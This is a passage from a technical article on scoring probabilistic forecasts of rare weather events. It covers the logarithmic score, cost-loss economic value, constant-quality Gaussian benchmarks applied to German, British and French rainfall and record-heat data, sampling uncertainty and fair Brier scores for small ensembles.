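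Ferro and Stephenson also insist on recalibrating the forecasts first, so that warnings are as frequent as events. Without this step, the limit can depend on how the forecaster's bias changes with the threshold. Finley warned about twice as often as tornadoes occurred, so an EDI from his raw counts would be hard to interpret. Recalibration hides such a bias, so they suggest reporting it separately. EDI can be high for some biased forecasts, since it equals 1 whenever there are false alarms but no misses. SEDI avoids this, but it is undefined if any of the four counts is zero.

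### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score works on the probabilities themselves and is strictly proper, like the Brier score. The penalty is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, and the score is the average penalty:

LS = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln fᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − fᵢ)]

A lower logarithmic score is better. A forecast of 30% scores 1.20 if the event happens and 0.36 otherwise. The five invented days from the first section have a logarithmic score of 0.534.

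This score also depends on the base rate. The climatological forecast scores

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is the *entropy* of the event, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. In the German sample it falls from 0.435 at 5 mm to 0.050 at 30 mm, a factor of 9, compared with 15 for the Brier score.

The skill score 1 − LS/entropy is 0 for the climatological forecast and 1 for a perfect one. For the five days it is 1 − 0.534/0.673 = 0.21, close to their Brier skill score of 0.22. Baggio and Muzy instead subtract one method's score from another's. This removes the part of the score that no forecaster can avoid and leaves the difference in error, but these differences still cannot be ranked across thresholds.

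The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for small probabilities. If the true probability is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.00008, or 0.8% of the climatological score, while the expected logarithmic score worsens by 0.014, or 25% of the entropy. This tenfold understatement of the risk may matter a great deal to someone who has to prepare for floods, but it barely changes the Brier score.

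The drawback of this sensitivity is that the penalty is infinite if the forecast is 0% and the event happens, and a single such day makes the average infinite as well. On the invented day in the first section, no ensemble member exceeded 30 mm, so the raw count gave a probability of 0%, while the fitted curve gave 6%. If more than 30 mm fell, the penalty would be infinite for the raw count and 2.8 for the curve. Replacing 0% with a small probability prevents an infinite penalty, but the result then depends on the probability chosen. The penalty is 4.6 for a replacement of 1%, 6.9 for 0.1% and 9.2 for 0.01%.

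### What a warning is worth

Economic value measures how much money a forecast saves a particular user. In the *cost-loss model*, the user can pay a cost C for protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. Protection saves money on average when the probability of the event is above C/L, the *cost-loss ratio*. If sandbags cost €1,000 and a flood would cost €50,000, the ratio is 2%.

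For example, a user of Finley's tornado warnings might lose 100 in each tornado without protection and pay 10 each time they protect. Never protecting would have cost 51 × 100 = 5100, and always protecting far more. Following the warnings would have cost 100 × 10 for protection and 23 × 100 for the missed tornadoes, or 3300 in all. With perfect forecasts, the user would have protected only 51 times, at a cost of 510. Compared with never protecting, the warnings saved 1800 of a possible 4590, so their value is 0.39.

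The same warnings have different values for other users:

| Cost-loss ratio | 0.5% | 1% | 1.8% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.69 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.39 | −0.86 |

The value is highest where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, here 1.8%. Always protecting and never protecting then cost the same, so the user has the most to gain from a forecast. This maximum value equals H − F, the Peirce score. At a ratio of 0.5%, protection is so cheap that always protecting is better than following Finley's warnings, which miss some tornadoes. At 50%, his many false alarms make following the warnings more expensive than never protecting.

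As the threshold rises and the base rate falls, the peak moves towards users with lower ratios, who need small probabilities. In Ben Bouallègue and Richardson's experiments, adding local variation or ranking the days with a forecast of 0% helped only users with ratios of about 2% or less. A 50-member ensemble cannot produce a probability between 0% and 2%.

The cost-loss model also gives the Brier score an economic meaning. Measure each user's expense as a fraction of the loss, and write α for the cost-loss ratio. If the event happens and the forecast f is below α, the user does not protect and pays 1 − α more than with perfect foresight. If the event does not happen and f is above α, the user wastes α. Adding up the extra expense over all ratios from 0 to 1 gives

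(1 − f)²/2 if the event happens

f²/2 if it does not

The Brier score is twice this sum, so it weights all cost-loss ratios equally. Half of the weight goes to ratios above 50%, but heavy-rain probabilities seldom get that high, so users with such ratios would hardly ever act on the forecast. Ratios below 5% get only 5% of the weight, although many of the users for whom rare-event warnings matter have ratios in that range.

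Other weights give other scores. Weighting each ratio α by 1/(α(1 − α)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%, gives the logarithmic score. Putting all the weight on 50% gives the share of wrong yes-or-no forecasts, which *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) includes among the proper scores. It is not strictly proper, because a forecaster could replace a true probability of 5% with 0% without worsening the expected score. Threshold-weighted scores similarly put weights on rainfall amounts.

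A user who knows their own cost-loss ratio can ignore other ratios, but a weather service has many users and rarely knows their ratios. The simple model also assumes that protection prevents the whole loss and that users care only about average expense.

| Measure | What it corrects | What it misses | As events become rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | Direct dependence on the base rate | Miscalibration; easy cases can raise it | The straight-line area from ensemble counts drops |
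| Peirce skill score | Credit for constant or random warnings | False alarms per hit | Usually falls towards 0 |
| Odds ratio | The odds before the forecast | How often the forecaster warns | Usually grows without limit |
| EDI and SEDI | The collapse of older scores to 0 or 1 | Bias, and how high the hit rate is | Settle at a value that depends on the system |
| Logarithmic score | Weak penalties for understating small risks | Dependence on the base rate, unless divided by the entropy | The raw score falls towards 0, but one event after a 0% forecast makes it infinite |
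| Economic value | Weight on users whom the forecast does not concern | Users with other cost-loss ratios | The peak moves to lower cost-loss ratios |

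## Is heavy rain harder to forecast than light rain?

The measures in the earlier sections give different answers. As the threshold rises, skill scores usually fall, the ROC area and the Peirce score can stay level, and the odds ratio usually rises. A forecaster who understood the weather equally well at every threshold would also have a falling skill score and a rising odds ratio, which explains much of the conflict. By that standard, the German and British forecasts are about as good for heavy rain as for light rain, but hourly forecasts in south-eastern France are probably worse for heavy rain.

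### Better odds for heavy rain in Britain

Göber and colleagues make the best-known case that heavy rain is easier to forecast. They compared forecasts from the Met Office's regional weather model from 1995 to 2002 with measurements from 42 British rain gauges. The forecasts gave the total rainfall between 12 and 18 hours ahead, and the thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 10 mm. The model counted as forecasting an event if its predicted total was above the threshold.

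| | Above 0.1 mm | Above 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the event before any forecast | 1:3 | 1:125 |
| Odds of the event after a forecast of it | 2:1 | 2:5 |
| Odds of no event before any forecast | 3:1 | 125:1 |
| Odds of no event after a forecast of none | 8:1 | 190:1 |
| Odds ratio | about 10 | about 60 |

A forecast of heavy rain was still wrong more often than right. But it multiplied the odds by 50, while a forecast of slight rain multiplied them by only 6. Forecasts of no event became slightly less informative at the high threshold, but not by enough to stop the odds ratio from rising. (The rounded odds in the table multiply to 16 and 76 instead of 10 and 60, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.)

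The model's lead over persistence, here a forecast that repeats the amount observed 24 hours earlier, grew even faster. The model's odds ratio was 5 times that of persistence for slight rain and 60 times for heavy rain. Part of this growth occurred because persistence was, by these figures, hardly better than chance for heavy rain.

Göber and colleagues concluded that the model had more skill for heavy rain than for slight rain, and suspected that heavy rain has clearer precursors. A deep low that is already well observed, or air with plenty of energy for convection, can signal a downpour many hours ahead, while drizzle has less obvious causes. They also advised against testing new models mostly on extreme cases.

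Four years later, Stephenson and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first study, questioned this reading because the odds ratio can rise while the Peirce score falls for the same forecasts (see the last section). Choosing between the two measures requires knowing how each would behave if forecast quality stayed the same.

### A forecaster of constant quality

Baggio and Muzy provide a model in which this can be calculated. The outcome is the sum of two independent parts, each with a normal distribution:

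outcome = μ + ν

The forecaster knows μ in advance but knows only how much ν varies. The *predictable share*, r, is the fraction of the outcome's variance that comes from μ. It is 0 if the forecaster can predict none of the variation and 1 if the forecaster can predict all of it. In this model, constant quality means that r is the same at every threshold.

Rainfall is not normally distributed, but each amount can be replaced by the value at the same percentile of a normal distribution. The wettest 1% of days remain the wettest 1%, so the yes-or-no events do not change. The assumption that remains is about how forecast and outcome vary together on the new scale.

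With σ for the standard deviation of ν and Q for the threshold, the chance of exceeding the threshold on a given day is

q = Φ((μ − Q)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A forecaster who states q every day is perfectly calibrated and has the best possible expected score. As the second section showed, this score is p(1 − p) − Var(q), so the skill score is Var(q) divided by p(1 − p).

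To find Var(q), one needs the average of q². Imagine that the same day could happen twice, with the same μ but a fresh draw of ν. The chance that both versions exceed the threshold is q². Over many days, the two outcomes have a correlation of r because they share the predictable part. The average of q² is therefore Φ₂(z; r), the chance that two standard normal variables with correlation r both exceed the threshold z, and

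BSS = (Φ₂(z; r) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Suppose r is 0.5, so the forecaster can foresee half of the variance. The skill score and the ROC area at three thresholds are then:

| Base rate | Average forecast before events | Average forecast before non-events | BSS | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 32% | 7.5% | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The skill score falls by almost two thirds from the first row to the last, although the forecaster knows exactly as much about the weather in both. For even rarer events, the score keeps dropping by slightly more than half each time the base rate falls tenfold.

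A forecaster with limited knowledge can seldom be confident that a rare event will happen. With a base rate of 50%, the forecast probability is above 50% on half of all days. With a base rate of 10%, it is above 50% on 3.5% of days, and with a base rate of 1%, on only one day in 2000. Most rare events therefore happen after a low forecast, and each adds nearly as much to the Brier score as it would under the climatological forecast.

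The two columns of average forecasts also explain why other measures rise. For calibrated forecasts, the skill score equals the average forecast on days with the event minus the average on days without it. As the threshold rises, this difference shrinks from 33 percentage points to 12, but the ratio between the two averages grows from 2 to about 15. On a typical day with a rare event, the forecast is low but far above normal. That is enough to rank the day above most others, and the ROC area depends only on this ranking.

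### Why the Peirce score can go either way

In Baggio and Muzy's simulations, the Peirce score of the better forecasts rises as events become rarer, whereas Stephenson and colleagues expect it to fall. The results are compatible because they apply to different warning policies. Baggio and Muzy warn whenever the forecast probability is above the base rate, which gives the highest Peirce score. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the ratio of warnings to events does not keep growing as events become rarer, and in their own data they issue as many warnings as there are events.

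Here are both policies for the same forecaster, with r still at 0.5:

| Base rate | Peirce score, warning above the base rate | Peirce score, as many warnings as events | Odds ratio, warning above the base rate | Odds ratio, as many warnings as events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 15 | 15 |
| 1% | 0.73 | 0.27 | 44 | 51 |

With a base rate of 1%, the first policy detects 89% of events but produces about 18 false alarms per hit. The second detects 27% of events and produces fewer than three false alarms per hit. Although the underlying probabilities are identical, the Peirce score rises under one policy and falls under the other, while the odds ratio rises under both.

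### The German forecasts at constant quality

To apply the model to the drop in Chi0's skill, we should compare the ideal forecast with DSC/UNC, the skill score Chi0 would have after perfect recalibration. In Gross and Möller's data, this score falls from 0.491 at 5 mm to 0.305 at 30 mm.

An r of 0.75 matches the value at 5 mm. Keeping r at 0.75 and changing only the base rate then gives predictions for the other three thresholds:

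| Threshold | Chi0's DSC/UNC | Ideal forecast with r = 0.75 | r that matches Chi0's DSC/UNC | r that matches Chi0's BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.491 | 0.489 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 10 mm | 0.443 | 0.442 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 20 mm | 0.343 | 0.360 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 30 mm | 0.305 | 0.302 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Chi0's discrimination falls by almost exactly as much as it would for a forecaster of constant quality. The result is similar for the other two methods, whose matching r falls only slightly between 5 and 30 mm, from 0.75 to 0.73 for CSG0 and from 0.72 to 0.71 for GEV0. Chi0's much lower skill score at 30 mm is therefore poor evidence that it distinguishes days with very heavy rain from other days less well than it does days above 5 mm.

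The skill scores in the last column are less favourable because miscalibration lowers them. An ideal forecast with r = 0.74 would have a skill score of 0.29 at 30 mm, but Chi0 has 0.21. The probabilities it issued were probably somewhat worse for heavy rain, and the error was more in the stated percentages than in the ranking of the days.

The close match at 30 mm is partly luck. With only 76 events, the estimate of DSC/UNC is rough. An r of 0.70 would give a ratio of 0.25 and an r of 0.80 would give 0.36, and 76 events may be too few to tell these apart. Monotone regression also makes DSC too large, especially for rare events. If the true ratio at 30 mm were 0.275, the matching r would be 0.72.

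Pooling the 12 stations raises r as well, because part of Chi0's apparent skill comes from differences between stations, such as the Zugspitze being wetter than Artern. We can roughly correct for this by using the plausible local base rates from the section on climatology and assuming that r is the same at all stations. The matching value of r is then about 0.71 at 5 mm and 0.72 at 30 mm. This makes the predictable share lower, but it still hardly changes with the threshold.

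The Gaussian assumption is harder to check. If heavy rain came mainly from small thunderstorms and moderate rain from large fronts, we would expect r to fall at high thresholds. A constant r is therefore a benchmark for judging whether there is a trend, and the German data happen to lie close to it.

### Clearer precursors without better forecasts

We can test the British odds in the same way. We assume that forecast and observed amounts have a constant correlation of 0.70 on the normal scale, which corresponds to an r of 0.49, and that the model forecasts each event as often as it happens. The only other inputs are the two base rates, 1 in 4 and 1 in 126.

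| | Above 0.1 mm | Above 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Odds after a forecast of the event, published | 2:1 | 2:5 |
| The same at constant quality | 3:2 | 1:3 |
| Odds ratio, published | about 10 | about 60 |
| The same at constant quality | 10 | 56 |

A forecaster equally good at heavy and slight rain would thus show almost the whole rise in the odds ratio from 10 to 60. The rounded odds imply ratios of 16 and 76 instead, but constant quality would then give about 16 and 100, so the published rise would be smaller than expected. Either way, the odds ratio does not support the claim that the model had more skill for heavy rain, though it does contradict the impression from measures such as the equitable threat score that the model was much worse at forecasting it.

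Rarer events do have more distinctive precursors in the Gaussian model, because an outcome seldom exceeds a high threshold unless its predictable part is also large. With r = 0.5, the predictable part on event days averages 0.6 standard deviations above normal if the base rate is 50%, 1.2 if it is 10% and 1.9 if it is 1%. This difference follows from the height of the threshold and doesn't require any extra understanding of heavy rain.

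*Predicting Failures of Point Forecasts* (2011), which studies forecast failures rather than rainfall amounts, describes the same two intuitions, that larger events are harder to predict because they are rare and that they are easier because they differ so clearly from the average event. Its ROC curves were better for the larger events. But in the Gaussian model, the area under the ROC curve also rises with event size when forecast quality is constant, so such curves alone cannot show whether larger events are easier to predict.

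A second British data set also fits a forecast quality that is roughly constant across thresholds. Stephenson and colleagues examined 6266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland from 1998 to 2003. They set the forecast and observed thresholds at the same percentile, so that warnings were as frequent as events. As the threshold rose, the extreme dependency score soon levelled off at about 0.65 for the forecasts and about 0.35 for persistence. In the Gaussian model, a constant correlation of 0.8 would give a score of 0.60 at a base rate of 10% and 0.65 at 1%, which is nearly as flat as the score they observed.

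### Hourly rain in France

Baggio and Muzy found a different result in French data. They forecast hourly rainfall one to six hours ahead at 268 stations in south-eastern France, using data from 2016 to 2018. Their neural network combined recent measurements from each station and its ten nearest neighbours with output from two Météo-France weather models. For each hour, it produced a probability of no rain and a lognormal distribution for the amount if it did rain.

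The thresholds were local percentiles of rainfall in wet hours, and only about 8% of all hours were wet. Half of the wet hours exceeded the lowest threshold, so its base rate was only about 4%. The highest threshold had a base rate of about 0.2%.

The skill score fell as the threshold rose, but the Peirce score stayed close to 0.85 one hour ahead and between 0.74 and 0.76 six hours ahead. The ROC area one hour ahead also barely changed, from 0.975 at a base rate of about 4% to 0.972 at a base rate of about 0.4%.

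In the Gaussian model, a level ROC area means that forecast quality declines. With a constant r, the area one hour ahead would have risen from 0.975 to about 0.993. The following table gives the r that matches each published area and includes Baggio and Muzy's wind forecasts in the same region for comparison. The base rates for wind were 5% and 0.5%.

| Forecast | ROC area, commoner event | ROC area, rarer event | Matching r, commoner event | Matching r, rarer event |
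|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, 1 hour ahead | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Rain, 6 hours ahead | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Wind, 1 hour ahead | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

These values of r are rough, because small errors in the area change r a lot when the area is close to 1, and because the true base rates varied between stations. Still, the predictable share for rain drops by about 0.2 at both lead times, and the share for wind drops by less.

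Baggio and Muzy suggest that the network can tell wet hours from dry ones more easily than it can tell extreme rain from moderate rain. Such a system would have nearly the same ROC area at every threshold. Suppose it predicted whether rain would fall but not how hard. Heavy rain would then follow the same forecasts as any other rain, so the hit rate would be the same at every threshold. The false-alarm rate would rise slightly as the threshold rose, because more of the wet hours would count as non-events. Heavy rain is harder to forecast than light rain in the sense that the forecaster can tell that it will rain but has little idea whether the hour will bring 2 mm or 20 mm.

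The contrast with the German results may come from the different accumulation periods. A 24-hour total averages out the exact timing and position of individual showers, while an hourly total at one gauge depends heavily on them. The two studies also differ in region, lead time and method, so this explanation is a guess.

### Too few examples to learn from

A forecasting system can also get worse at high thresholds because of how it was trained. Baggio and Muzy trained a second set of networks with the same inputs and internal design, but trained each one to predict only whether rainfall exceeded a single threshold.

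| Training method | ROC area, 1 hour ahead, base rate 4% | 1 hour, 0.4% | 6 hours, 4% | 6 hours, 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.941 |
| One threshold at a time | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.872 |

The single-threshold networks and the full-distribution network forecast the more common event almost equally well. For the rarer event, the single-threshold networks do much worse than the other, especially six hours ahead. At the highest thresholds, their skill score six hours ahead was negative, while the full-distribution network's score also fell but stayed above zero.

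The weather was equally predictable for both methods, so the extra loss comes from the training. The rainfall data contained about 3.4 million training cases, but at a base rate of 0.4% only about 14,000 were events, many presumably from the same storms. A network trained only on ones and zeros learns little from the rest, because an hour that just missed the threshold has the same label as a completely dry one. Training on the full distribution lets a network use moderate rain to learn how the chance of heavy rain changes with the weather.

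In the Gaussian model, the ratio of the full-distribution estimates' squared error to that of the single-threshold estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to p ln(1/p) as the base rate p becomes small. This factor falls almost sixfold between base rates of 4% and 0.4%. The formula assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right type of distribution, which nobody can be sure of for rain. Baggio and Muzy tried two other distributions for the French rainfall amounts. One scored nearly the same as the lognormal, and the other, the Weibull, scored slightly worse.

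## How many heavy-rain events does a comparison need?

Heavy rain is as rare in test data as in training data. At high thresholds, the precision of a score depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the number of days. As a rough guide, a skill score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.05 with 75 independent events and 0.12 with 14. Comparing two methods on the same days usually takes fewer events, but several events from one storm provide little more information than a single event.

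### Events matter more than days

If rare events happen independently, their number in a sample typically differs from the long-run average by about the square root of that average. The relative error is therefore about one over the square root of the count, which for the German data is 3% for the 1380 events above 5 mm and 11% for the 76 above 30 mm.

The same rule roughly holds for the Brier score, because most of the squared error comes from days with the event. The climatological score of a rare event is close to p, so

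BSS ≈ 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (number of events)

At 30 mm, Chi0's squared errors add up to 59 and the climatological forecast's to 75, which gives a skill score of 0.21. Another thousand dry days with forecasts near 0% would add almost nothing to either total, so they would not make the score any more certain.

To see how large the uncertainty is, suppose a calibrated forecaster says 50% before half of the N events and almost 0% before the rest. The first half add 0.25 each to the summed Brier score, and the second half add about 1 each. Because the forecaster is calibrated, N/2 non-events also follow a forecast of 50%, and they add 0.25 each. The total is about 0.75N. For rare events, always forecasting the climatological frequency gives a total of about N, so the skill score is about 0.25.

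The variance of this total is the sum of the squared penalties, 0.5625N, so the standard error is 0.75√N, or 1/√N of the total. For the skill score, an extra event also raises the denominator, so we subtract 0.75 from each event's penalty before squaring. The squares then sum to 0.1875N, which gives the skill score a standard error of 0.43/√N.

| Independent events | Relative error of the Brier score | Standard error of the skill score |
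|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27% | 0.12 |
| 35 | 17% | 0.07 |
| 76 | 11% | 0.05 |
| 201 | 7% | 0.03 |
| 500 | 4% | 0.02 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. Other forecasts would give somewhat different values, but halving the standard error always takes four times as many events.

### Fourteen events at Aachen

Gross and Möller publish Brier scores for one station, Aachen, over 731 days. Measured against Aachen's own base rate, the skill scores are:

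| Threshold | Events | Raw ensemble | Chi0 | CSG0 | GEV0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 216 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 5 mm | 95 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 10 mm | 35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 15 mm | 14 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The raw ensemble seems to forecast rain above 15 mm best, and all four methods have more skill at 15 mm than at 10 mm. But this agreement is weak evidence, because all four start from the same ensemble and are tested on the same 14 events. If those days happened to be easy to forecast, every method benefited.

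A small difference in rainfall on two days could change the result. Suppose the ensemble gave two of the 14 events a probability of 80%. If 14.8 mm had fallen on each of those days instead of just over 15 mm, the ensemble's skill score would have dropped from 0.32 to 0.11.

The ranking at 15 mm is just as fragile. The raw ensemble beats Chi0 with a Brier score of 0.0127 against 0.0129, a difference of about 0.15 in total squared error over two years. Lowering the forecast before a single event from 40% to 30% would add almost as much error.

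Aachen had about seven such days a year, so collecting 75 would take more than a decade, and the forecasting system would change in that time. A slide from the US Weather Prediction Center's *Brier skill scores for six statistical methods for 3 precipitation thresholds* notes that models now change every year. It also says that the study it describes, which covered four cold seasons, stopped at 2.5 mm because too few cases were expected above that. Using more stations helps, but *Radar Maxima* had only limited evidence about rain above 5 mm in an hour, and less at higher thresholds, even with a year of forecasts for 399 stations.

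### Intervals for the two scores

For independent cases, the standard error of the Brier score is the standard deviation of the squared errors divided by the square root of the number of cases. In *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score and Brier Skill Score*, Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008) derived an exact formula that calculates the score's variance from simple averages of the forecasts and outcomes. The verification software described in METplus' *Appendix D Confidence Intervals* uses this formula. The Brier skill score is a ratio, so its bias and variance can only be approximated.

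In simulations, Bradley and colleagues found that it takes a few hundred forecasts to establish any skill for infrequent events. The formula above gives a similar number. If the event happens on 5% of days, 300 days contain 15 events, and a skill score of 0.25 is slightly more than two standard errors above zero.

Wilks (2010) reports in *Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score under serial dependence* that tests of the skill score detect skill more easily than tests of the raw Brier score. The advantage is largest for weak forecasts of rare events. The skill score largely removes the effect of a sample with unusually many or few events. In the simple case above, comparing the raw score with a fixed climatological score would require three times as many events to reach the same certainty.

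### Several events from one storm

All these calculations assume that events are independent, but rainfall events often come in clusters. Oberstdorf and the Zugspitze, two of the three wettest German stations, are only about 50 km apart in the Alps, so one storm can bring more than 30 mm to both. A storm can also last two days. If the 76 events came from 38 storms with two events each, and the two forecasts in each pair were equally good or bad, the relative error would be 16% instead of 11%.

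Wilks found that intervals that ignore dependence between successive days are too narrow, especially for accurate forecasts and rare events. Accurate forecasts vary with the weather, so their errors cluster in time as the weather does.

The usual solution is *block resampling*, a form of the bootstrap. The analyst divides the record into blocks, such as weeks, and draws blocks at random, allowing repeats, until the new record is as long as the old one. The analyst calculates the score for perhaps 1000 such records and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores* recommends keeping all locations together if they are strongly correlated, so that each block contains complete maps.

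Recent studies choose blocks to suit the weather:

| Study | What it resamples |
|---|---|
| *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) | Five-day blocks of forecast start dates |
| *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) | Seven-day blocks for Miami-Dade, and whole storms in simulations |
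| *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) | Whole atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain |

The right block length is partly a matter of judgement. In the record-heat study in the first row, repeating the analysis with blocks of one and ten days led to the same conclusions.

Resampling cannot make up for a lack of events. At a station with one event in 731 days, about 37% of samples drawn day by day would contain no event and so have no skill score. The other samples would contain only that same event, one or more times.

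### Comparing two methods on the same days

The difference between two methods' scores can be much more precise than either score. At 30 mm, an error of 11% in Chi0's Brier score is about 0.0008, as large as its advantage over GEV0. But both methods were scored on the same 76 events, so much of this error is shared and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose method A gives 30% before one event and 80% before another, while method B gives 25% and 75%. A's squared errors are 0.49 and 0.04, and B's are 0.56 and 0.06. Each method's error changes by about 0.5 from one event to the other, but the difference between the methods' errors changes only from 0.07 to 0.02. The analyst should therefore subtract one method's errors from the other's day by day and calculate an interval for the average difference. In block resampling, this means drawing the same dates for both methods.

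Differences between two methods' scores can also be less dependent in time than the scores themselves. In *contingency table statistical significance*, Moninger compares two weather models on a yes-or-no score over successive periods. Each model's score was strongly correlated from one period to the next, but the difference between the two scores was not. This may not hold for every pair of methods, so blocks remain the safer choice.

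Calculating a paired interval requires the daily forecasts, not just the averages Gross and Möller published. Without those forecasts, we can't tell whether Chi0's lead at 30 mm is more certain than the 11% indicates.

### Record heat: 654 events in 13.7 million cases

Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, provide a large example with temperature instead of rain. They compared two sets of forecasts for 2022, up to seven days ahead. One came from WeatherNext 2, Google's machine-learning ensemble, corrected with EMOS, and the other from STAC, their own neural-network correction of forecasts from the machine-learning model Pangu-Weather. The four thresholds, from lowest to highest, were the local 99th percentile for the month, the monthly record from 1979–2017, and that record plus 0.5 and 1 standard deviation (SD) of daily temperature.

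The frequency ratio in the table is the total forecast probability divided by the observed frequency, so 1 is ideal. The Brier difference is STAC's score minus WeatherNext 2's, in units of 0.0001. The brackets contain 95% intervals from seven-day blocks.

| Threshold | Events | Frequency ratio, STAC | Frequency ratio, WeatherNext 2 | Brier difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 307,394 | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.01) | 1.33 (1.28 to 1.37) | −0.34 (−2.11 to 1.57) |
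| Record | 42,007 | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.16) | 1.97 (1.79 to 2.19) | −2.52 (−3.14 to −1.91) |
| Record + 0.5 SD | 6,106 | 1.02 (0.87 to 1.19) | 3.24 (2.67 to 4.18) | −0.84 (−1.08 to −0.56) |
| Record + 1 SD | 654 | 0.91 (0.59 to 1.77) | 6.71 (4.04 to 14.86) | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.08) |

If the 654 events at the highest threshold were independent, the ratios would have an error of about 4%. STAC's interval is far wider, about as wide as the square-root rule gives for 13 independent events. The events are not independent, because each case is one combination of grid cell, start date and lead time. One hot day at one cell can therefore count up to seven times, and a heatwave covers many neighbouring cells.

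Even so, the data are enough to detect large errors. WeatherNext 2 with EMOS clearly forecast the most extreme heat too often, probably by a factor of at least four. We can't yet tell whether STAC forecast it too often or too rarely.

At thresholds above the record, the Brier difference shrinks at each step, as Chi0's lead did in the German data. But when divided by p(1 − p), STAC's lead grows from about 8% at the record to 19% and then 38%. The interval for the 38% figure runs from roughly 17% to 56%, so STAC is clearly ahead, but by an uncertain amount.

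STAC's lead at the record threshold came mostly from calibration. When Wang and colleagues recalibrated WeatherNext 2's probabilities for that threshold by monotone regression on earlier forecasts, its score became slightly better than STAC's, by 0.20 in the same units. The interval ran from 0.66 in WeatherNext 2's favour to 0.21 in STAC's, so it is unclear which was better after recalibration.

### Too few ensemble members

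A small ensemble adds an error that more events cannot remove. Suppose the true probability on some day is q, and each of M members independently exceeds the threshold with probability q. The share of members above the threshold is right on average, but it has a variance of q(1 − q)/M. This adds to the score of a perfect forecaster:

expected score = q(1 − q) + q(1 − q)/M

= (1 + 1/M) × q(1 − q)

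The factor is the same every day, so it also applies to the average score. *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) gives this result for calibrated ensembles with independent members. The Brier score is 10% worse with 10 members than with infinitely many, and 2% worse with 50.

The loss of skill follows by dividing by the climatological score. If BSS is the skill with infinitely many members, M members lose

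(1 − BSS)/M

The loss is larger where skill is low, and there is also less skill to lose. The table shows this for the Gaussian forecaster of constant quality from the last section, with r = 0.5:

| Base rate | Infinitely many members | 50 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With 10 members, the forecaster loses a fifth of the skill at a base rate of 50% but nearly three quarters at 1%. A small ensemble therefore makes heavy rain look harder to forecast than it is. With 50 members, the effect is modest. If the raw ensemble at Aachen were calibrated, the effect would be less than 0.02 at every threshold, much less than the sampling error.

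The ordinary Brier score can also favour the wrong ensemble. If the members exceed the threshold with probability g instead of q, the expected score is

(g − q)² + g(1 − g)/M + q(1 − q)

Lowering g below q increases the first term but reduces the second, which comes from the random scatter of the members. For events with a probability of 1/(2M) or less, g = 0 is best. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, gives the example of 50 members and an event that happens 1% of the time. An ensemble then gets its best ordinary score by never forecasting the event.

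The *fair Brier score* removes the effect of the scatter. For a forecast f from M members and an outcome y, it is

(f − y)² − f(1 − f)/(M − 1)

The second term is an unbiased estimate of the scatter, calculated from the ensemble itself. If 3 of 10 members exceed the threshold and the event happens, the ordinary score is 0.49 and the fair score is 0.49 − 0.21/9 = 0.467.

A guide to the Python verification package `scores` compares the ordinary and fair Brier scores on simulated data in which the event happens half the time. One ensemble has two members, drawn with the correct probability of 50%, and the other has 20 members, drawn with a probability of 40%. The biased ensemble gets the lower, and so better, ordinary score (0.272 against 0.378), while the correct one gets the lower fair score (0.253 against 0.260).

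If 1 of 10 members exceeds the threshold on a single day and the event does not happen, the fair score is 0, the same as if no member had exceeded it. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* shows that this odd result is necessary, because otherwise an ensemble could improve its score for rare events by never forecasting them.

Whether to use the fair or the ordinary score depends on the question. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses fair scores to compare ensembles of different sizes. For GenCast, Price and colleagues chose the ordinary score because they wanted to judge the probabilities from the finite ensemble as issued. Those probabilities include the scatter that comes from having few members, which affects anyone who uses a 10-member forecast.

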